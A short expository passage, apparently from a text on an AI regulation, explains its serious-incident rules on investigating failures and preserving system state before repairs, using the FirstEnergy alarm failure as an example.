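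The Act's rules on serious incidents deal most directly with unexplained failures. The supplier must investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This protects evidence that a quick repair could destroy. A full restart of FirstEnergy's computers, for example, would have restored the alarms but might have erased the stalled program's memory, which engineers could have used to find the fault. An operator in an emergency would still have good reason to restart first, so the system needs to save a copy of its state automatically before anyone has to make that choice.
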